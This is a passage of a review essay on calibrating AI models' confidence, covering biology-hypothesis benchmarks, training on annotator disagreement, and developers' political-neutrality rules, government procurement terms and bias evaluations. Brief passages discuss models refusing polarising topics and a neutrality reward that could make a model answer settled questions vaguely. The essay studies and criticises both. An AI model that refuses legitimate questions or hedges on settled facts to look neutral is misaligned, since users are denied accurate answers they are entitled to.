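The two frontier models ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but their Brier scores were worse than if they had given every hypothesis a 50% probability. Their probabilities were usually too low. A biologist who didn't know that the researchers had built the test so that half of the hypotheses were true would also start with a low probability, because only about 9% of the drug measurements in the original data showed a significant effect, and about 10% of the gene measurements showed that the cells needed the gene.

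Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration a little but made their rankings worse. Adjusting their probabilities afterwards with a simple formula, fitted to labelled examples, brought their calibration close to that of Ibis0. A good part of Ibis0's lead in the Brier score therefore comes from fitting its probabilities to how often hypotheses in this benchmark are true. AUROC better shows whether it learned anything about evidence in training, because such adjustments leave AUROC unchanged. The AUROC of the version that answers immediately rose from 0.66 to 0.77, just ahead of Claude Opus 5, and the classifier reached 0.82.

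Even AUROC can reflect prior knowledge as well as the ability to weigh evidence. On the genetic variants, the classifier gave the correct answer an average probability of 73% before it had read any evidence, and reading 16 results raised this by only 5 percentage points. Just over half of the test answers in that set had also appeared as evidence for other hypotheses in the training or validation data. When Igoe and colleagues removed the affected questions from all three sets, the average scores hardly changed, so memorised answers don't seem to explain the result.

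To isolate the effect of the evidence, they added the results one at a time and measured how much each one changed the model's odds, the probability of true divided by the probability of false. A model that goes from 50% to 80% has raised the odds from 1 to 4. If its updates are the right size, hypotheses that get this boost should have four times the odds of being true as ones that started at the same probability and didn't move. They summarised this with a slope, β, which is 1 when the updates are the right size and below 1 when the model overreacts.

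For untrained Qwen3 without reasoning, β was 0.13. At that rate, a result that moved the model from 50% to 80% justified a move to only about 54%. Training raised β to 0.89, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. The classifier had the best Brier score and AUROC, but its β was only 0.41. A model can give good probabilities overall and still overreact to each new study, which matters if people consult it as research comes in. Random variation in the written probabilities lowers the measured β, so it probably somewhat overstates the untrained model's overreaction.

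Igoe and colleagues trained classifiers on two of three kinds of biology and tested them on the third. The classifiers stayed calibrated but mostly lost the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. They may have stayed calibrated only because half of the hypotheses in every set were true. This makes it doubtful that a model trained on cancer cells could judge the evidence from a sleep trial.

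The paper also reports that Ibis0 gains about 2.5 times as much information as the best frontier model when choosing which experiment to look at next, but the models were tested differently. The frontier models picked an experiment directly, while Ibis0's probabilities went into a program that calculated how informative each experiment was likely to be. When Ibis0 had to pick directly, it did no better than the others, so its advantage came from combining its calibrated probabilities with the program's calculation.

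### Noticing which evidence is missing

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) trains a model to judge whether it has enough evidence to answer a question, whereas the model in EDB-Bio judges a hypothesis. The method, SuffiCE, makes several versions of a question with a known answer, each with a different subset of the evidence. A medical case might include only the patient's history, the history and an X-ray, or all the evidence. The model answers each version ten times, and the share of right answers becomes the target for its confidence on that version.

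The next step is to ask the model whether it should answer now or seek more information. Its confidence, q, is the probability it gives to answering, as a share of the probability it gives to the two options together. If s is the share of right answers, the training loss is

−s ln q − (1 − s) ln(1 − q)

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of p, the true chance of being right. But the loss is linear in s, so the errors average out over many examples and the expected loss is still lowest at q = p.

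As with the model that always states 70%, calibration alone isn't enough. A model that is right 10% of the time without a crucial paragraph and 90% of the time with it could state 50% in both cases and still be calibrated. Li and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is the sum of the error in the average confidence for each question and the error in how confidence changes between versions of the same question. In this example, the first error is 0 and the second is 0.16. They also report the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in accuracy when the model gets more evidence.

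These results are for Qwen3.8-27B, the largest of the three Qwen models they trained. The squared error is measured against the share of right answers, so it isn't comparable with the Brier scores above.

| | Squared error: before | After | AUROC: before | After | Correlation of changes: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency admissions | 0.127 | 0.080 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
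| Medical exam cases | 0.143 | 0.091 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Questions needing three paragraphs | 0.182 | 0.092 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.72 |

The improvement is clearest on questions that need facts from three paragraphs in a row. When given the first two paragraphs but not the last, one model was right 6% of the time. Its confidence was 71% before training and 16% afterwards. Before training, the model seems to have become more confident with each relevant paragraph, even when it still lacked the facts needed to answer.

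One of the medical cases is a two-day-old boy with a blocked bowel. Given his history and an X-ray, a model named the right disease in 4 out of 10 attempts. Its confidence was 99% before training and 51% afterwards. The X-ray shows a blockage but not its cause. When the researchers added a biopsy that confirmed the diagnosis, the model was right every time and the trained version's confidence rose to 97%.

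Varying the evidence was essential, because the model did worse on every measure when Li and colleagues trained it only on cases with all the evidence present. The training sets were small (140 to 200 questions each), and nobody has yet tried the method with real patients.

SuffiCE needs questions with known answers, so a developer can't apply it directly to magnesium. A model that is missing a biopsy result can ask for one, but it can't find a large magnesium trial because nobody has run one. A developer could instead show the model different sets of studies on the same claim and reward it for matching the grade that a panel would give each set. The model would then have to recognize that a second careful trial should raise the grade and that five more weak ones might not.

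### How far to rely on panels

Lacombe and colleagues point out that experts' confidence labels change over time. A model that has memorised "medium confidence" from a 2021 report may keep repeating it after new studies have changed the evidence. This is another reason to train models to grade the evidence they are given, and to let them search for newer evidence. Bodies such as the IPCC reassess many of the same topics every few years, so successive reports could supply examples in which the claim stays much the same but the evidence changes.

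Experts can also be wrong. Tayebi Arasteh's collection includes 395 medical practices that were standard until a randomised trial overturned them. A high grade doesn't guarantee that a claim is true, so a model that called the evidence strong before the decisive trial may have described it correctly. Turning a grade into a well-founded probability is harder, because the model would need to know how often claims with that grade hold up, and this rate can't be calculated from a list of failures. Measuring it would require grading many claims and then waiting for better trials.

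The lack of coverage is probably the more serious problem. The two US panels in Tayebi Arasteh's collection, on preventive care and public health, together supplied only 346 claims. People ask chatbots about supplements, diets, back pain and many other things that no panel has graded, or that a panel graded for a different group of patients. A model trained on panel grades would have to generalize to these questions. The evidence so far is discouraging. The clinical probe did no better than chance on an unfamiliar grading system, and the biology classifiers lost most of their ability to rank hypotheses in an unfamiliar field.

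Until training generalises better, a model could write out GRADE's steps as it follows them. For magnesium, it could give its reason for each level it deducts, then state the grade. The grade might still be wrong, but the person asking could check each step against the studies.

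## Questions on which people disagree

People can disagree about whether a reply is sarcastic or a joke is offensive, and no expert panel decides the answer. Developers who want a model to recognise sarcasm or offence usually ask several people, called annotators, to label each example, and train the model on the label that most of them chose. A post that three of five annotators find offensive then gets the same label as one that all five do, and the model learns to be equally sure of both. Some researchers instead use the share of annotators who chose a label as the confidence the model should have in it.

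### Training on the split

In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) did this with three sets of short texts: 5,912 replies labelled sarcastic or not, 2,594 comments labelled positive or negative, and 9,649 posts labelled offensive or not. Between three and six people labelled each text. On average, 76% of them chose the majority label for the replies, 75% for the comments and 83% for the posts. The model must pick a label, give its reasons, and state a confidence between 50% and 100%.

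Their method, DPUA, has two phases. The first is ordinary fine-tuning on example outputs. The datasets contain no written reasons, so GPT-4o wrote them after seeing how the annotators had split. It explained the majority label and pointed out what might make people disagree. If C is the share of annotators in the majority, the loss is

(C − 0.4) × label loss + 0.1 × (1.1 − C) × reasons loss + confidence loss

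When people agree unanimously on a text's label, the label has a weight of 0.6 and the reasons have a weight of 0.01. When people split 60/40, the weights are 0.2 and 0.05. The model therefore learns labels mostly from texts people agree on, and the reasons get more weight when people disagree.

The second phase uses GRPO with two rewards added together. GPT-4o-mini compares the model's reasons with the reference ones, and the stated confidence, q, earns

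1 − |q − h|

where h is the share of annotators who chose the same label as the model. If 60% of them called a reply sarcastic, "sarcastic, 60%" earns 1, "sarcastic, 90%" earns 0.7 and "not sarcastic, 90%" earns 0.5.

One test item is a conversation in which Steve says "hi!" and gets the reply "HELLOOOOO STEVE!", which 60% of annotators considered sarcastic. The untrained model, Qwen3-8B, labeled the reply sarcastic with 88% confidence. After DPUA, its confidence was 64%, and its answer included the possibility that the reply was just playful.

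The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy against the majority label, and the average gap between q and h.

| Training | Sarcasm: accuracy | Gap | Sentiment: accuracy | Gap | Offensiveness: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 0.42 | 76.9% | 0.24 | 67.5% | 0.27 |
| Majority label only | 84.4% | 0.22 | 82.6% | 0.25 | 81.7% | 0.20 |
| Label, reasons and confidence, equally weighted | 84.0% | 0.16 | 82.4% | 0.16 | 80.4% | 0.17 |
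| DPUA | 85.6% | 0.15 | 83.8% | 0.15 | 83.6% | 0.16 |

DPUA was one or two points more accurate than training on the majority label alone, although adding reasons and confidence to plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy by up to 1.3 points. Most of the reduction in the gap came from including the confidence in fine-tuning, and the rest of the method contributed fairly little.

A gap of 0.15 is hard to interpret because five people are a small sample. If 70% of the population would call a post offensive, a model that gave a probability of 70% would differ from the split among five annotators by 0.17 on average. Lu and colleagues also don't compare DPUA with a model that always gives the same confidence. Suppose 40% of the sarcasm texts had 60% agreement, 40% had 80% and 20% had 100%, which matches the real average of 76%. A model as accurate as DPUA that always gave 76% would have a gap of about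 0.16 if its errors fell on the most divided texts. So DPUA may have learned mainly to give moderate confidence on everything. The correlation between the model's probabilities and the annotators' shares rose from 0.61 to 0.70 on sarcasm, but part of that increase comes from choosing the right label more often.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* by correlating q(1 − q) with h(1 − h), so a model scores well only if it is less sure where people are more divided. They also compared DeepSeek's reasoning models, which come from correctness-only training, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. On texts where at least a third of annotators dissented, the reasoning models' estimates of the split were closer than the chat models' in only 18% of comparisons. Asking the chat models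 to reason step by step usually improved their estimates, so the training is a more likely cause of the reasoning models' poorer estimates than reasoning itself.

### The share who agree becomes the target

A developer doesn't need several opinions on each question. Suppose one person, drawn at random, says whether they accept the model's answer, and the loss is the squared error. If a share *a* of the population accepts it, the expected loss is the same as for the Brier score, with *a* in place of p:

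(q − a)² + a(1 − a)

The model does best by stating the share of people who agree, even if it only ever gets one person's opinion on each question.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Judging with Confidence* and use it to train models to predict which of two replies people would prefer. With one label for each of 50,000 pairs, the average squared gap between Gemma-2-9B's prediction and the measured share fell from 0.107 to 0.076. Fine-tuning on ten labels for each of 5,000 pairs reached only 0.097. The two versions also used different algorithms, so this doesn't prove that labelling more pairs helps more than collecting more labels per pair. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing a range of personas, which may not disagree the way real people do.

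Lu and colleagues base their reward on the absolute gap instead of the squared one, which matters when there are few annotators. A model minimises the average absolute gap by predicting the median of the possible splits, and the average squared gap by predicting their mean. If 70% of the population would call a post offensive, the median split among five annotators is four to one, so the model does best by saying 80%. If 90% would, all five annotators will call it offensive 59% of the time, so the best answer is 100%. Their reward therefore encourages some overconfidence, which using the squared gap would avoid.

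### Who is on the panel

Suppose 70% of the public and 98% of specialists accept a claim about food safety. A developer asks randomly chosen people whether the claim is true and trains a model on their answers with squared error.

| Who judges the claim | Best confidence to state | Chance that five judges disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 70% | 83% |
| Half public, half specialists | 84% | 58% |
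| Specialists | 98% | 10% |

The claim and the evidence are the same in every row, but a model trained on the public's answers learns to present the claim as contested, while one trained on the specialists' answers learns to present it as nearly settled. If the panel is drawn from the public, a model that states 98% has an expected loss 0.078 higher than one that states 70%, so training would push it away from the specialists' view.

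Neither figure is the probability that the claim is true. But if the specialists have weighed the evidence competently, the question is settled, and a model that gives the claim a 70% probability shows false balance, which means presenting a well-supported claim as if the evidence were much more evenly divided.

Specialists are the right panel for only some questions. A linguistics professor has no special authority on whether most readers would find a post insulting, because that is a fact about readers. Economists are the right panel for whether immigration raises rents, but not for choosing between the competing values in the immigration debate.

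*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a paper on measuring agreement, recommends that researchers document who their annotators were. A developer could go further and name the panel in the question. "What share of US adults accept that this food is safe?" and "What share of toxicologists accept that this food is safe?" have different correct answers, and the same reward could train a model on both. The model would then be openly reporting opinion, so a reader wouldn't mistake 70% for the probability that the food is safe.

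### Several answers instead of one number

Stating 50% confidence in an answer leaves out what the other possibilities are. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extend RLCR, the single-answer confidence reward, so that a model writes several answers with a probability for each. If it gives K answers, and cᵢ is 1 when answer i is on the list of accepted answers and 0 otherwise, the reward is

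R = Σ cᵢ − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

An answer with chance pᵢ of being accepted adds, on average,

pᵢ − pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K − (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/K

This is highest when qᵢ = pᵢ, and when the two are equal, it rises with pᵢ. The model therefore does best by listing the K most likely answers and giving each its true probability. If it repeats an answer, it loses the whole reward.

They trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers to each question on three kinds of task. The first is diagnosis from a patient's symptoms and history, where the answer key lists every plausible condition. The second uses HotpotQA questions with one or both of the necessary paragraphs removed. Each has one right answer, but the model often can't tell what it is. The third is short programming problems, which many different programs can solve. For comparison, they sampled three separate answers from an RLCR model.

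| | Right answers per set of three | First answer right | ECE of first answer | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: RLCR | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 | 1,378 |
| Diagnosis: three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 | 510 |
| Missing paragraphs: RLCR | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 | 1,782 |
| Missing paragraphs: three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 | 622 |
| Programming: RLCR | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 | 518 |
| Programming: three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 | 251 |

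(For RLCR, "first answer" means one of the three samples chosen at random.)

The lists contained more right answers on every task. They also used less than half as many tokens, because the RLCR model repeats much of its reasoning each time. But on diagnosis, the first answer listed was right 12 points less often, a drawback for anyone who reads only that answer.

Calibration got worse on the questions with missing paragraphs. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three only 27% of the time. If the confidences always add up to 1, each is too high by (1 − 0.27)/3, or 0.24, on average, which is close to the reported ECE of 0.21 across all three answers. A lower total would have earned a higher reward, but the model didn't learn to give one. Allowing "none of these" as a fourth entry might help, since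 the probabilities could then correctly add up to 100%.

When it works, a list of possible answers is more useful than one answer with lowered confidence. Suppose a patient has a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen. A doctor who reads "appendicitis, 50%" knows to be careful, but one who reads "appendicitis, 50%; kidney stone, 40%" also has a reason to order a urine test. Lists also suit questions with several right answers, where Goloburda and colleagues found that stated confidence works badly. A model asked to name a main faction in the English Civil War could list the Royalists and the Parliamentarians and be nearly certain of both.

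A developer could train the model to match a poll on immigration levels, listing "more", "fewer" and "about the same" with the share of people who choose each. That would show how opinion divides, but not people's reasons, which are more useful to someone trying to make up their mind.

### Information or noise

All of these methods assume that a split among people is worth learning, but whether it is depends on what caused it. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that annotators often differ because a text is ambiguous or because several labels are correct. It uses the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. Annotators' backgrounds also affect their labels. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) cites a finding that conservative annotators are less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A majority vote hides this difference,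 and its result depends on which group happens to be larger.

Supporters of this view also point out that splits persist when researchers collect more labels, in one case 100 for each of about 3,000 items. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if everyone makes a random mistake 20% of the time, the split stays at about 80/20 however many people label the item.

Labels also contain plenty of plain error. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), the annotator whose labels served as the reference graded 232 images again after three months and changed 54% of the exact labels, mostly to a neighbouring grade. Among images that got a visibility grade both times, 89% stayed on the same side of the line between good and poor. The coarse judgement was fairly reliable, but a model trained to match the exact grades would have learned a good deal of noise.

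The simplest way to tell whether people hold firm but opposing views or are each unsure is to ask the same people twice. Two questions might each split people 70/30. On the first, everyone has a firm view and gives the same answer a month later. On the second, each person is unsure and says yes 70% of the time, so only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% repeat their answer. A single round of labels can't distinguish these cases. Yet *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported asking the same people twice.

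*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter test that asked annotators for reasons. For 500 pairs of sentences, four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither, and explained each label. At least a month later, they reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, with names removed. They no longer stood by 11% of their own labels. Dropping those raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeping only the labels that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69, but the self-check is the fairer test because filtering by majority removes minority views by design. After the self-check, the pairs still had 1.5 different labels on average, down from 1.8, which suggests that much of the disagreement was error but a large part was not.

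A third approach is to look at who disagrees. Real differences of opinion should follow some feature of the annotators, unlike careless mistakes, which should be scattered. NUTMEG estimates a separate true label for each group of annotators, along with how often each annotator answers carelessly. In simulations with a 20% minority, it recovered the minority's views far better than a majority vote did when the groups often disagreed. However, the simulated annotators behaved exactly as the method assumes. With real people, a developer also has to guess which groups matter.

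In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the reviews from VariErr and split the variation between sentence pairs, individual judges, and particular combinations of labeller and judge. Judges accounted for the largest part, and some annotators consistently accepted each other's labels more than expected. Chew and colleagues read this as a sign of more than one valid interpretation. But there were only four annotators, and the differences between judges may largely reflect how strict each one was. Chew and colleagues also warn that specialists and novices could form two stable groups without both being right.

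The food safety claim, for example, could pass all three tests as a real disagreement, because members of the public who reject it may reject it again next month, defend their reasons, and differ systematically from the specialists. A better test is to show people the evidence and ask again. If the public moves towards 98%, the original split reflected a lack of information, and a model shouldn't copy it. If people understand the evidence and still disagree, the cause may be their values, but it might also be distrust of the source.

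Many people would probably keep their views on immigration after reading economists' findings about it. That would be a good reason to treat the question as open, whether public opinion was split 70/30 or 50/50. A model that based its confidence on that split would change its answer whenever the polls changed.

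## Rules for contested political and moral questions

Developers can't use a scoring rule to train a model's answer on how many immigrants a country should admit, so they write down the behavior they want and train the model to follow it. Any such rule must be limited to certain questions, because a model that presents both sides on immigration shouldn't do the same for the boiling point of water.

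### Where the line falls

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it wants its Claude models to stay accurate on every topic, avoid volunteering political opinions, and offer several perspectives when there is no "empirical or moral consensus". *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic's long statement of Claude's intended character, repeats this guidance almost word for word. The last rule applies both when evidence is thin, as with magnesium supplements, and when values differ, as with immigration, so a model could follow it and still treat the two kinds of question alike.

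Two other passages in the constitution limit how far Claude should rely on consensus. Claude should match its confidence to the evidence, even when official scientific or government bodies take a different position. It should also avoid deliberately vague answers meant to escape controversy, which Anthropic calls "epistemic cowardice". If a health agency overstated the evidence for magnesium, Claude should say that the trials are weaker than the agency claims.

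OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for its models, sets different rules for factual and moral questions. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws and the range of views without taking a side. But OpenAI treats some moral questions as settled. Its models should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong, and should answer "yes" without qualification when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

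When a topic has several sides, OpenAI wants the model to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence can conflict, as in the earlier food safety example, where 30% of the public but only 2% of specialists rejected the claim. The doubters should get almost a third of the answer if the model goes by public acceptance, but a sentence at most if it goes by the evidence.

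In July 2025, *Executive Order 14319* (Trump, 2025) required US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, includes a duty to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, ideological neutrality, bars models from slanting their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

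The two principles can conflict. The order's description of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Whether unconscious bias affects hiring is partly an empirical question. Under the truth-seeking principle, a model should report the research with as much confidence as the evidence supports, but a cautious vendor might read the order as a warning against mentioning the concept at all.

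The order's examples are less contentious than its definition. In one, an image generator changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers, which is a factual error. In another, a model said a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's Model Spec includes nearly the same question, and its approved answer is that misgendering one person to stop a nuclear war would be okay.

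All of these rules are defaults. A business that builds a debate-practice app on Claude can turn off balanced perspectives, and OpenAI lets users and developers ask for a one-sided case.

### Enforcement through contracts

Vought (2025), director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. New contracts for language models must include terms on both principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the rules. The guidance doesn't bind national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

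At a minimum, agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model and its test results, guidance for users, and a channel for complaints. They can also ask for the system prompt's instructions (which the model receives before a conversation) for responding when information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation, as well as the results of political bias tests and scores comparing the model's performance on ambiguous and straightforward questions.

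Vought doesn't set a pass mark for any test. If a vendor refuses to fix a violation that an agency identifies, the agency can terminate the contract, and under the order the vendor then pays to remove the system. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, has been drafting stricter terms for AI contracts in a clause titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Vought's summary of the neutrality principle had left out the words "such as DEI", but the draft clause again names DEI as a dogma, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The clause would also let the government test a system and suspend its use until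 problems are fixed to the government's satisfaction. The March version called for contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance. A June revision dropped those words, so contractors would have to ensure compliance, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

Nobody can guarantee every answer a language model gives, and many contractors resell a model that another company trained. A strict duty might therefore push vendors towards bland answers. Officials are probably more likely to report an answer that sounds partisan than an evasive one, although evading a factual question also violates the truth-seeking principle.

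### From a written rule to a reward

The companies disclose only part of how they train models to follow these rules. Anthropic describes a method called character training, which uses reinforcement learning to reward responses that better match a list of written traits. One trait is to avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues where reasonable people can disagree. Another is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal.

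Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* adds that Claude produces much of the training material. Claude writes conversations in which the constitution might matter, writes responses that fit it, and ranks possible responses. Such rankings can train a reward model, as human preferences do in RLHF, but Anthropic doesn't describe that step or publish how much weight each trait gets.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives less detail. No single method teaches everything in the Model Spec, and OpenAI lists the calibrated expression of uncertainty among the behaviours that may need their own techniques. According to the post, OpenAI writes such rules because intelligence alone doesn't determine how a model should trade one value against another. In mathematics, by contrast, a more capable model can often work out the right answer without detailed rules.

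The missing weights matter because a reward for sounding neutral can conflict with a reward for accuracy. Suppose a grader estimates the probability g that the writer of an answer is liberal, and gives a neutrality score of

1 − 2|g − 0.5|

A model states plainly that humans have caused most of the warming since 1950. The grader puts g at 70%, so the answer scores 0.6 for neutrality. A vaguer answer, that scientists hold a range of views, leaves g at 50% and scores 1. If the plain answer gets 1 for accuracy and the vague one 0.5, and neutrality has weight w, the totals are

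plain: 1 + 0.6w

vague: 0.5 + w

The vague answer scores higher whenever w is above 1.25. This reward is invented, and neither company describes one like it. But a trait such as "nobody could tell my politics" creates the same incentive to be vague on any settled question that one party disputes. Whether the model still answers accurately depends on how heavily training weights accuracy against that trait, which outsiders can't see.

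### Two tests of even-handedness

Anthropic measures the result of its training with pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing political sides, such as asking for arguments for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policy. The November 2025 version has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses. A pair counts as even-handed if the two responses are similarly deep, engaged and well supported. The grader also recorded whether responses acknowledged the opposing view and whether the model refused.

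Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 at 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%, GPT-5 at 89% and Llama 4 Maverick at 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of responses, compared with 35% for Sonnet 4.5. Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate, at 9%.

The gaps among the top four models are too small to mean much. The Claude models also ran with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results, so the scores can't isolate the effect of training.

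To check the grader, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a subsample. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, since two graders that each passed a random 90% of pairs would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The two models may also make the same mistakes because they learned from much of the same text.

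A more serious problem is that the test doesn't measure accuracy. The grader looks for similar strength of evidence on both sides, but some prompts ask what research supports a position, and research doesn't always support two opposing positions equally. When it doesn't, the test would give an accurate model a lower score than one that padded the weaker case. Anthropic's rules require accuracy on every topic, so a model could score 100% on this test and still break them.

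OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics. The five range from charged liberal to neutral to charged conservative. On border policy, for example, the neutral prompt asks about security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, and the charged conservative one says the country "is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, graded each response from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It checked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason.

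OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 for bias, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts. Charged prompts produced more bias, and liberal ones had a stronger effect than conservative ones. GPT-5 thinking was both the grader and one of the models tested, which may have skewed the results in its favor.

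OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users show signs of political bias. Most people aren't asking about politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If 1% of responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

The grader penalises selective coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so someone must decide which viewpoints are legitimate. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argues that OpenAI's paper doesn't match the company's talk of objectivity. Four of the five faults do mostly concern how the model talks to the user, and a model could avoid them all while getting its facts wrong.

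Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since superseded all their models in these two tests with newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so the scores are now more useful for judging the tests than for choosing a chatbot.

### Pressure from science sceptics

A model that has learned to respect every viewpoint might give way when a user doubts something the evidence has settled. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested for this in three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The prompts covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some were questions about an established finding, and others stated a common myth as the user's own belief. Cheon added a neutral remark, an expression of concern, mild scepticism or strong scepticism, and collected 135,000 responses. A program then counted phrases that asserted the consensus, hedged, or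 presented the two sides as comparable.

None of the models shifted to false balance when the user was sceptical. On climate, Llama's rate of phrases asserting the consensus rose from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185 with a strongly sceptical one. Qwen's rate rose by 0.054 and Mistral's barely changed. Concern alone had almost no effect on any of them, so the models were reacting specifically to doubt. A separate judge compared pairs of Llama's answers and found the answer to the sceptic more assertive in 63.6% of pairs, a real difference but much smaller than the near-tripling of the phrase rate suggests.

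Llama's reaction may not be a good one. The evidence for climate change is the same whoever asks, so a calibrated model's confidence shouldn't change. It would be reasonable to explain the evidence more fully to someone who doubts it, but counting assertive phrases can't show whether the model is explaining or merely insisting.

The climate result also didn't hold in other settings. When users repeated vaccine myths, strong scepticism lowered Llama's rate of assertive phrases by 0.050, whereas it had raised the rate by 0.133 for climate myths. In conversations with five increasingly sceptical messages about climate, Llama's average assertiveness hardly changed, but only because it defended established facts less firmly (down 0.38) and corrected myths more firmly (up 0.50). Mistral, which had seemed unaffected by scepticism, became more assertive by the fifth message. Cheon suspects that it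 had barely detected the scepticism before. A probe of its internal activity distinguished neutral prompts from strongly sceptical ones only 72% of the time, compared with 100% for the other two models. The long conversations covered few questions, so the sizes of the changes in them are uncertain.

Cheon left value-laden questions out of the main results, so every question in them had a right side to defend. A model that keeps its position whenever a user pushes back would do well on this test but badly on contested questions such as immigration. To detect this problem, a test would need to apply the same pressure on contested questions, where the model should stand by the empirical findings without challenging the user's values.

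### Who decides what is settled?

Anthropic argues that Claude should be reticent about political opinions partly because it talks to a great many people at once. A slight push from Claude in one direction could shift opinion across a society, while one person who shares an opinion influences a few others. Anthropic also compares Claude to professionals who serve the public and generally keep their politics to themselves. OpenAI argues that forming opinions is part of personal autonomy, so its model should help users explore a question without steering them.

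Reticence may also increase users' trust. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the Stanford economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in models' answers on contentious topics, and more users trusted the models when prompts made their answers more neutral. However, people may trust an answer because it doesn't challenge them rather than because it is accurate.

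Critics of reticence worry that it leads to false balance. If a political party starts to dispute a vaccine's safety, the topic becomes political and a rule to hold back on controversial topics then applies, even though the trials haven't changed. Under one trait Anthropic has used in training, it isn't Claude's place to push people to challenge their perspectives. This would make the problem worse, because someone who believes a vaccine myth needs to hear that it is false. The constitution's rule against vagueness supports telling them, and Anthropic says that it revises its traits regularly, so current models may not have learned this one. Refusing to discuss a polarising topic isn't neutral either. OpenAI's rulebook treats it as an agenda in itself because it tacitly endorses the status quo.

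Other critics object to relying on consensus. Someone has to choose whose agreement counts, and if most specialists in a field share the same politics, those politics may partly explain their agreement. A model that defers to them would then present one side's views as established fact. This worry is strongest where a field's findings depend on contested definitions, such as what counts as discrimination, and weakest where others can check the results by measurement.

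Under each of the texts, someone has to decide which questions are settled. Trump's order gives the government a say over which ideas are dogma, and a later president could write a different list. Anthropic lets Claude disagree with official bodies, which avoids that problem but leaves the judgement to the model and the company that trained it. OpenAI chooses which moral questions to treat as settled. Few people would object to its choices on slavery and genocide, but many would object if it treated abortion as settled in either direction.

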